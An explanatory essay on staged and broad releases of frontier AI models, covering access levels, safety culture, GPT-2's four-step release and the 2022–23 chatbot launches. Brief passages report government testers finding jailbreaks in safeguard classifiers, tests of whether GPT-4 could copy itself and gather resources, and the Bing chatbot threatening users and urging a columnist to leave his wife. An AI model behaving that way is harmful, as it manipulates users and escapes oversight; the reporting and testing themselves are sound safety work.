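# Staged and broad release of frontier AI models, and what the pace of release shows about safety culture

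## Release stages, access limits and safety culture

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models. Each company mostly decides for itself when to release a new model, who gets it first, in which countries, and with which functions blocked. In a broad release, every customer gets the model on the day the company announces it. In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users, or with a weaker version, and widens access in steps. A model reaches general availability when any ordinary customer can use it.

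*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) found no standard for a responsible release and no body that could set one. Three years later, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) still found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. Developers therefore choose their own release dates, and people take a long wait as a sign of care and a quick launch as a sign of haste. Supporters of quick launches argue for iterative deployment, which holds that early release lets everyone learn from real use while the stakes are low. How well the timing reflects a developer's care depends on what the developer did before the release, most of which outsiders can't see.

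### From training to open weights

Training doesn't end at a single clear point. Developers save and test several versions of the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, along the way. Anthropic described this process in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it announced in April 2026 and withheld from the general public. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's staff tested multiple snapshots of the model, as well as a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. At this stage, a developer can retrain or shelve a model without anyone outside the company knowing, and it loses little beyond the money it spent on computing.

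The first users are usually the developer's own staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organisation that built it, where it already does useful work. An internal model often has fewer safeguards than the version customers will use, and more access. It may read the company's private code, write to experimental code and launch training runs. Anthropic feared that Mythos Preview might damage internal systems, so it held a 24-hour alignment review, its first such review, before opening an early version to wide internal use on February 24, 2026.

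A developer can switch off an internal model at any moment, but it can't easily undo the model's work. Code the model wrote stays in the codebase, and experiments it ran shape the next model, which is why Kwon and Casper place internal deployment "upstream" of what customers later see. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead define internal deployment as the use of a model for privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or making training data. This applies even if customers can buy the same model, so internal deployment continues after release.

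Outside testers, often government institutes, get access next. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to external groups, including government organisations, who tested it for cyber risks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, try non-public versions of their safeguard classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The government teams found jailbreaks, or ways of getting help that the safeguards should have blocked, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. A developer can still easily withdraw a model at this stage, provided that the testers have an account and not a copy of the weights.

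On April 7, six weeks after wide internal use of Mythos Preview began, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a limited preview in which a small number of partners could use the model for cyber defence. In a limited preview, the developer knows who each customer is and can cut off any customer's access.

At general availability, the developer no longer knows who the model's users are. People reach the model through a website or an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests. The developer can still slow or block accounts, tighten safeguards, or withdraw the model. But by then businesses have built on it, so withdrawing it hurts them as well as the developer.

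Publishing a model's weights is the one release step that a developer cannot reverse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do after release while the model is on servers it controls: monitor, throttle, revoke, patch and retire. It can do none of these to a copy that someone has downloaded. Many frontier models' weights are never deliberately published, but the earlier release stages are reversible only while the weights stay secret. Solaiman records that in 2022 Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion by hosting it, with the weights to follow later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

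### The gradient of release and structured access

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, sorted the publicised generative systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access because she wanted to avoid the argument over "open" versus "closed" models.

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
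| Gradual or staged | Partial releases spread over time | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Programmable access, sometimes with further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Everything, training data and code included | BLOOM, GPT-J |

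As release becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study more of the system, but the developer has less control over what they do with it. Closed release makes misuse easier to limit but concentrates power in a few rich companies. Solaiman treats both the loss of control and the concentration of power as drawbacks, and does not say which level of openness is best.

The staged level fits the list a little awkwardly because it describes a change in access, while the other five describe a fixed level of access. GPT-2, for example, began as a staged release but would count as downloadable today. Solaiman also treats gating, or admitting only approved people, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Gated downloads tend to leak because researchers share the files. Classifying a release therefore requires knowing both what the developer released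 and who received it.

The follow-up paper *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether a model is available from whether people can use it in practice. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it took at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Using a closed model through a free chat window takes no special hardware and very little skill, which helps both ordinary users and unskilled criminals. An open model may therefore have fewer users than a closed one.

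Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, points out in *Structured Access* (2022) that a model is both information and a tool. A developer can give people the model file, or keep the file and let them use the model in limited ways. Shevlane calls the second arrangement structured access. It relies on use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what, either through the model's design or through procedures such as vetting and quotas. It also needs controls on modification and reproduction, because users could otherwise get around the use controls by retraining the model to drop them, or by training a new model on its answers to imitate it.

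Shevlane argues that developers cannot publish "how to" information in part and hold back only the dangerous uses, because no amount of it allows only the good ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that its makers at Microsoft published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about its offensive output. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. For a similar reason, he does not count GPT-2 as structured access. OpenAI first published smaller versions, which were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, and nothing stopped users from altering them.

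Structured access leaves the decisions to companies with something to sell. Shevlane accepts that this is a problem and answers that governments could set the access rules, as they already forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. He adds that giving everyone a copy doesn't spread power in the way people assume, because each user gains the freedom to use the model but no say over how others use it. In practice, there has often been no outside rule-maker. Anthropic chose which organisations got access to Mythos Preview, and external researchers had to rely on public models, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026).

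### Four meanings of "slow"

People call a release slow when the developer waits a long time after training to release the model, gives only a few users access at first, releases it in fewer countries, or blocks some of its functions. These measures guard against different risks.

A gap in time gives the developer a chance to test and fix the model, but its length is hard to measure because there is no agreed starting point. The six weeks for Mythos Preview start with the first wide internal use of an early version, so they include some time when Anthropic was still working on the model.

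Limiting the first users, as in Project Glasswing, can give defenders a head start over attackers, even if the model finished training only a week earlier. Limits by country may result from local law, trade policy or commercial judgement rather than danger. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* notes that Chinese firms could use none of the US models in its comparison and relied on weaker domestic ones. Blocking a function removes one hazard without restricting the rest of the product. Shevlane gives the example of a Google image service that could recognise only the faces of a particular set of celebrities, and only for customers Google approved.

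A developer can combine any pace of release with any access limits. One might launch a model worldwide within days of training but have it refuse all questions about dangerous biology. Another might hold a model for a year, then release all its capabilities to everyone. Ranking the two by days before release would rate the second as more cautious, which could easily be wrong.

### Safety culture and why outsiders have to infer it

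The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in 1986 in a report on the Chernobyl accident. The term spread before people agreed on its meaning, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in an organisation and its staff, which ensures that nuclear safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, uses the phrase "protection and safety" and no longer mentions nuclear plants.

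On this definition, a safety culture gives each risk the attention its significance warrants, so a company that ships a fairly harmless model quickly has done nothing wrong. The group also expected an operator's safety policy to override production and project schedules where necessary. One sign it suggested looking for was how managers talk with staff when a plant's restart is delayed for safety reasons. A delay can therefore be evidence of a safety culture if safety was the reason for it.

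Because attitudes can't be observed directly, the IAEA group proposed to judge them by their tangible effects. It expected every operator to insist that "this is what we do already", so it listed more specific things to check, including whether staff follow procedures when a quicker method is available, whether rewards depend on output alone, whether promotions take account of a person's attitude to safety, and whether people report their own errors. Checking these things requires asking people inside the organisation.

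Chernobyl itself shows that judging from outside can mislead. In 1986 the group relied on the account of the Soviet authorities, who blamed the operators almost entirely. Its 1992 revision for the IAEA withdrew part of that blame. Some of the supposed violations had broken no rule, and nobody had corrected a dangerous flaw in the control rods that engineers at another plant had noticed in 1983. The group now traced the accident to a deficient safety culture across the Soviet design, operating and regulatory bodies as well as at the plant. Many of the right requirements had existed on paper, but nobody had enforced them. The operators had also disabled the emergency cooling system for longer than they needed to. They had permission, and the group believed that this made no difference to the accident, but it still saw a sign of a poor safety culture. Outsiders may therefore learn very little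 about safety culture from a written policy, and can learn about it from an act that was allowed and did no harm.

Kwon and Casper point out that the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with real-time monitoring data, whereas outsiders know only what an AI company chooses to disclose about its internal use of a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. However, the summaries are confidential and leave out the underlying test data, and the law provides no independent check on them.

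Voluntary disclosure is patchy as well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, including whether a company discloses the stages of a model's release. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, although many of the indicators had changed. Release dates probably attract so much attention partly because they are among the few things everyone can see.

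### Five questions for every release

Comparing releases fairly means putting the same questions to each of them, whichever company is involved.

A developer may limit access to a model because its leaders chose to, because a government required it, or because a written policy left the leaders no choice. In a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own framework for catastrophic risks, did not require it to hold the model back. The restriction was therefore a judgement by Anthropic's leaders, and it does not oblige anyone to restrict a future model.

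Developers may delay or restrict a model's release for several reasons, including safety concerns, a shortage of computing power, legal trouble and an unfinished product, and more than one may apply. Shevlane describes OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3 behind an API as partly commercial and partly a precaution against misuse. A developer's stated reason is more credible when the details fit it, for instance when a hold attributed to cyber risk ends after the cyber safeguards have improved.

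The length of a hold on a model's release depends on which two dates it is measured between. Counting from the end of training, from first internal use or from the public announcement can give very different figures for the same model.

If nothing changes while a developer delays a model's release, the delay only postpones the risk. During the delay, the developer may fix a safeguard or defenders may patch their software. A rival may also launch something similar, which removes the point of waiting.

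Developers usually used their models themselves while withholding them from customers. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that Mythos Preview had raised its staff's productivity fourfold on average. A company that withholds such a model gives up sales, but it has a tool that its competitors can't buy.

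## GPT-2 in 2019: a language model released in four steps

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, and published larger and larger versions of it before releasing the full model on November 5. This was the first well-known staged release of a language model, and GPT-2 is the example for the staged level in Solaiman's gradient of release. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) called it the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret on safety grounds.

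OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full version had about 1.5 billion parameters, or individual weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for a page, but it was unreliable. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it wrote a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water. The jump in quality still surprised people who knew the field. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching a dialogue model's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and said GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns shocked him.

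### The decision in February

The announcement listed four ways people might abuse such a model: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. OpenAI therefore released only the smallest version, with a research paper and the code to generate text from it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

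OpenAI made this choice itself. The only written policy it cited in the announcement was its Charter, where it had predicted a year earlier that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. The company called the decision an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

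In the announcement, OpenAI promised another public discussion in six months but gave no date for releasing the full model. It began using the term "staged release" only in May, a change that MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its stance. The four steps therefore look more planned in hindsight than they did in February.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with it |
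| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | 8% | Research paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a first analysis of how to detect them |
| August 20 | 774 million | 50% | Technical report, a standard agreement for sharing models with partners |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detection model, a model card |

(OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

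### What OpenAI learned between the steps

From May, OpenAI shared the two unreleased versions with partners in AI and security. By August it was working with four research organisations. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the model. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrower set of texts).

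The Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the samples to imitate how a disinformation campaign would work, so the 72% figure measures what the model could do with a human editor, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. A later Cornell survey compared the model's sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. By the same measure, the August release had already added most of the danger, and withholding the full model for another eleven weeks prevented very little.

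The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the resulting versions produced propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could misuse the model. OpenAI also looked for signs of actual misuse. It found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases, and it concluded in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence of safety, because anyone could download the smaller models and run them privately, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat.

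Detection went less well. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell the full model's output from human-written web pages, and it detected about 95% of the generated text. In August the company had estimated that a useful system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The difference matters because people wrote most of the text online in 2019. Suppose that 100 posts out of 10,000 are machine-written, and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human-written ones, so about five in six of the posts it flagged would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag only about ten human-written posts.

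OpenAI also found that a detector trained on a larger model's output became more accurate and harder to fool. Withholding the largest model therefore made it harder for anyone outside the partnership to build a detector, and OpenAI said it published the full weights in November to help with detection. Much was learned about the risk during the nine months, but no defence met OpenAI's own standard.

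### Copies of the model

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated how long it might take someone to copy GPT-2. The earlier GPT had taken eight graphics chips a month to train. GPT-2 was ten times larger, so it would need about 80 chips for a month, which anyone could rent from Amazon for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Howard expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months (*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, 2019).

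By June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model the size of the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it. The cost was low because Google had lent him the chips for free. He planned to publish the weights on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. When he evaluated the model, he found it wrote no better than OpenAI's smallest version. He still decided not to release it because, as he explained in a follow-up post, *Addendum*, somebody could use it as a shortcut to a stronger model.

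OpenAI reported on August 20 that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size version. Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published one. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the computing cost at about $50,000, in line with Howard's estimate, and Google again supplied the chips. The students, who had never worked on language models before, adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to study fake news detection. Their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most tests. They argued that copying was so easy that secrecy protected nobody, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text.

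After August, OpenAI was withholding something the public could already get elsewhere. The hold had kept a full-size model from the public for about six months, longer than Howard's minimum, partly because other developers had cooperated. The Grover team at first kept its larger versions private, the startup AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator, and Hugging Face decided not to publish a large GPT-2 model for conversation.

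Holding back the full model may also have encouraged some of the copying. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement, later suspected that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong (Clark, 2024, *Import AI 375*). Nobody can test this, but the Brown students subtitled their post "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too".

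Howard thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government already running a disinformation campaign, and $100,000 is a trivial sum for such a government. The delayed release was a bigger obstacle to petty spammers and to the small organisations that might have worked on defences.

### Publicity or rehearsal

Many researchers thought that OpenAI was advertising a harmless model by calling it dangerous, an objection that critics revived in 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview. The best evidence for this view was that OpenAI let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement, while academics got only the small one. The digital rights group EFF objected that this left nobody able to judge how advanced the model was, and that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted by The Next Web, knew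 of no researcher who had seen the large model. François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, was among those who called the release a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat.

The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton made the fullest case on his blog. He pointed out that the big news stories coincided with OpenAI's own post, and concluded that the company had probably orchestrated them. He considered GPT-2 good but ordinary work that any of tens of laboratories might produce within a month or two, so he thought withholding it achieved nothing. The public got an equivalent after six months, later than he had suggested. He also granted that OpenAI's staff may have been sincerely worried when they read the model's fake articles. A company can be worried about a model and still enjoy the attention, so evidence of a press campaign doesn't settle whether the concern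 was real.

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse. The unicorns in the famous story had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He also cited a set of unselected samples that seemed much worse than the ones OpenAI had chosen to show, but later corrected this because he had linked to the wrong file. The actual unselected samples were much closer in quality to the chosen ones.

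Zhang's better argument was that society has to restrict access to technologies that destroy things physically, but that technologies that deceive lose most of their power once everyone knows about them, as happened with Photoshop. This applies better to fake news than to spam or abuse, which do damage through volume even when nobody believes them. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

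Supporters saw the release as practice for handling more dangerous models. OpenAI had described it from the start as a case study for later decisions, and it got the discussion it wanted. Within two weeks, its staff had debated their critics on a live-streamed panel hosted by the podcast TWIML. A writer at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, credited the decision with starting a debate about when researchers should publish, which the writer called the most attention-grabbing in AI governance that year. Other developers copied the staged approach, and OpenAI joined a Partnership on AI project on publication norms.

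The final step is the clearest sign that OpenAI meant the staged release as a rehearsal. By November, other developers had released larger language models, so holding back GPT-2 no longer protected anyone. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it had kept to the schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. It also published unflattering results, including its detector's shortcomings. Those disclosures are better evidence of care than the nine-month delay, because the last part of the delay no longer reduced risk.

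As a trial of staged release, GPT-2 also exposed a weakness in the method. The developer picks who gets early access, so testers may fear losing it if they report something embarrassing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers instead.

### What OpenAI could have known

In February 2019 nobody had seen what the public would do with a model that wrote this well, and a release could not be undone. A short delay was reasonable on those grounds, since it would set research back by some months if it proved unnecessary. Howard, who set out to make the case for release, concluded that he didn't know whether OpenAI should publish. He thought some warning was better than none, and compared a sudden release to a "zero-day" attack in computer security, in which defenders learn of a flaw only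 when someone exploits it.

OpenAI had used a similar comparison when it called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the vendor has patched it. The EFF replied that no vendor can patch a society's vulnerability to fake text, so there is no natural point at which secrecy is no longer needed. The detection results support this. OpenAI could have answered much of the criticism in February by naming an end date and giving academics access along with the journalists, but it didn't begin sharing the model with researchers until May.

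OpenAI could also have tested more of its concerns first. Clark conceded in 2024 that it had studied synthetic news articles but had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation. Such gaps, he said, made its claims harder to trust. He found that every misuse on OpenAI's list had since happened, mostly with much better systems released far later. The misuses spread once products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. OpenAI had not foreseen this because it had imagined attackers as skilled as itself. He thought the most disruptive use so far was mass-producing low-grade content to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

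Clark was criticising his own past work, which makes these admissions more credible. He was also arguing against licences for AI developers while working for one, Anthropic, but his point about cost doesn't depend on his motives. He estimated that the cost of training GPT-2 had fallen from about $50,000 in 2019 to about $250 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 cost at around $20. Even if every laboratory had followed OpenAI's example in 2019, a hobbyist could have built the model five years later.

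## ChatGPT, Claude, GPT-4 and Bard: competition over release dates in 2022 and 2023

By late summer 2022, several companies had language models at least as good as anything on the market but had not released them to the public. Google had announced its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021 but had shown it only in narrow demonstrations. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, had a working version of its chatbot Claude. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4. On November 30, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which ran on a model older than GPT-4. By the end of March 2023, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google had all released chatbots too.

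| System | When the model existed | First access for outsiders | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Early 2022 (underlying model) | November 30, 2022, free to anyone who signed up | 8 to 11 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | February 7, 2023, inside Bing; March 14 under its own name | 6 to 7 months |
| Claude | Spring or summer 2022 | March 14, 2023, on request | 7 to 12 months |
| Bard | May 2021 (LaMDA's announcement) | March 21, 2023, by waiting list in the US and UK | 22 months |

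Google waited longest by this count, but it announced Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and some of its staff said Bard wasn't ready.

### Anthropic's decision to wait

Anthropic had about 50 employees when it finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, knew a release could make the company rich and famous. He decided to continue internal safety testing instead, and said he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo. "But it's not totally clear-cut."

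Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Amodei gave the same account on a podcast in February 2026 and called the decision "very commercially expensive". He had feared that an arms race would leave too little time to build the systems safely.

Anthropic's earliest public explanation, in a March 2023 essay on its safety views, is more useful as evidence than later ones because the company gave it before the story had become part of its reputation. Anthropic dated the first Claude to the spring of 2022 and said it had chosen to use the model for safety research rather than deploy it. It said it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Nobody has published internal records from 2022 that would confirm this account, so it depends on what the company and its chief executive have said since.

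### ChatGPT as a "research preview"

OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes that none of the staff had found the chatbot especially useful (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, recalled in OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch* that the executives spent an entire meeting some weeks before the launch debating whether to release it.

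Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that staff saw ChatGPT as a more polished version of two-year-old technology, and as a way to fix some of its flaws with feedback from the public. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that some employees worried the company was rushing out an unfinished product, but that Sam Altman, the chief executive, went ahead because he hoped to beat a competitor to market and wanted to see how ordinary people would use ChatGPT.

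Hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to be a hit. Employees bet on how many users it would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million in five days. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realise it had launched, according to reporting that Willison (2023) quoted.

Helen Toner, an OpenAI director when ChatGPT launched, testified in 2026 that the board learned of the launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. She was a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, which a jury rejected that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In OpenAI's defence, ChatGPT added little new capability, since developers had been able to pay for closely related models through OpenAI's API since early 2022. The new part was a free chat window,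 and neither the executives nor the staff foresaw how much that would matter.

### Bard and Bing

At a staff meeting in December 2022, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, answered that people trust Google's search results, so a chatbot that made things up would hurt Google more than it would hurt a start-up. This concern was about reputation as much as safety, though at the time both were reasons to hold LaMDA back.

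Once ChatGPT began to look like a threat to search, Google created a "green lane" to speed up its ethics and safety reviews. On February 6, 2023, a day before a Microsoft event, it announced Bard, a chatbot built on a smaller version of LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that the head of Google's responsible-AI reviews had overruled a risk evaluation that found it was not ready. She replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch. Google opened Bard to a waiting list in two countries on March 21, but did not release it in the European Union until July.

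Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and could use its models. On February 7 it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, for people on a waiting list, and five weeks later it confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. Within days of the launch, users published long conversations in which the chatbot threatened them or, in the case of a *New York Times* columnist, declared its love and urged him to leave his wife. On February 17, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day, saying that very long conversations confused the model. It began relaxing the limits the following week.

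Of the four companies, Google changed its behaviour the most. It had a model, reviewers and a reason to wait, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT led it to stop waiting within about two months. Microsoft was the challenger in search, so it had much less to lose than Google from an embarrassing chatbot.

### GPT-4's testing period

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it about seven months later, on March 14, 2023. In its announcement, OpenAI described the interval as six months of work on making the model safer, but in the system card it described it as eight months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration.

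Of the releases in this period, GPT-4's has the best public record of what the developer did while it waited to release the model. More than 50 outside experts, in fields from cybersecurity to biological risk, tried to get harmful output from early versions. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. It found the model ineffective at this, although the testers couldn't fine-tune the model and didn't have the final version. By OpenAI's own measure, the finished model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content.

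The system card also discussed the danger that a launch would set off a race. OpenAI had asked forecasters how the timing and publicity of the release would affect other developers. They predicted that waiting a further six months, which OpenAI did not do, would reduce the pressure to accelerate, as would a quieter launch.

OpenAI's seven months of testing before GPT-4's official launch look shorter because people with access to the new Bing were using the model five weeks before that launch. Microsoft had also used GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board had reviewed it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, an account of the evidence at the 2026 trial. OpenAI's precautions therefore didn't cover everyone using its model, because Microsoft also had access to it and had different incentives.

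### "Decoding Intentions" and OpenAI's board

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner compared the conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic in *Decoding Intentions*, a report on how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time and was also a director at CSET, the Georgetown policy centre that published the report.

The report is about costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions that will lose the sender money, reputation or political standing if it fails to keep its word. A sender can make four kinds of costly signal: it can tie its own hands with a public commitment, accept sunk costs at the start, accept installment costs that fall due later, or take on reducible costs, which it can earn back over time. Most of the report deals with states, but one of the three case studies covers companies that release language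 models.

In that case study, the report treated the GPT-4 system card as a real but unsuccessful signal. OpenAI had spent time and money on it and had admitted its product's faults, but excitement over ChatGPT's release four months earlier had drawn attention away from it. The report said ChatGPT had also led competitors to speed up or bypass their safety reviews, and gave Google's green lane as the example. It said Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to cause by holding Claude back until another company had launched a similar product. The report classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost, and argued that the company had not been trying to win the money back through a larger market share.

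Altman reprimanded Toner for the paper. In an email to colleagues, which the *New York Times* obtained, he wrote that criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight", and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work, but later told the board she wished she had phrased parts of it better. Altman then sounded out other directors about replacing her. Tasha McCauley, another director, told the court in 2026 that Altman had lied to a colleague by saying McCauley wanted Toner removed. A person familiar with Altman's view told the *New Yorker* that he had been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate the board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarised the leaks about this dispute.

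The board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, and he was back within five days. Toner said that after years of such incidents the four directors could no longer believe what he told them (Fortune, 2024), so the dismissal should not be attributed to a paper about release dates. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is better evidence about oversight. The directors were supposed to supervise the company, but they could not weigh the risks of launching ChatGPT because nobody had told them about it.

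### What Anthropic gave up

Perrigo's estimate that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars may be right, but it relies on hindsight. A sacrifice shows commitment only to the extent that the company expected to make it, and in the summer of 2022 nobody knew what a chatbot was worth. If, a few days before ChatGPT reached a million users, OpenAI's staff guessed that it would get no more than 100,000, Anthropic can't have been sure that it was giving up billions. Anthropic was also smaller and less well known than OpenAI, so Claude might not have become as popular as ChatGPT.

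Anthropic also benefited from the hold. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety trusted Amodei more because they read it as a sign that he put safety ahead of money and acclaim. Jack Clark, by then Anthropic's policy chief, told Perrigo the company was betting that "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* reported that the company's safety focus was helping it win corporate customers by the time it was worth $183 billion. In November 2026, as Anthropic went public, Singh's *Anthropic* retold the story of the hold as one the founders stood by in front of investors. These benefits make the hold look more like what CSET calls a reducible cost than an installment cost. A company that cared only about profit could also accept a cost it expected to earn back, although in 2022 it would have needed unusual foresight to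 plan on this.

Delaying Claude was also a strange signal because Anthropic did it quietly. The company had made no public promise about Claude that it could have broken, and it explained the delay only when it was about to launch, so other developers could hardly have followed its example before then.

### Whether the delay slowed anyone

ChatGPT arrived about three months after the date Perrigo gives for Amodei's decision. If releasing Claude earlier would have set off the same boom, Anthropic delayed the boom by about three months, or by about half a year if Claude was ready in the spring. No other developer is known to have delayed a release because Anthropic did.

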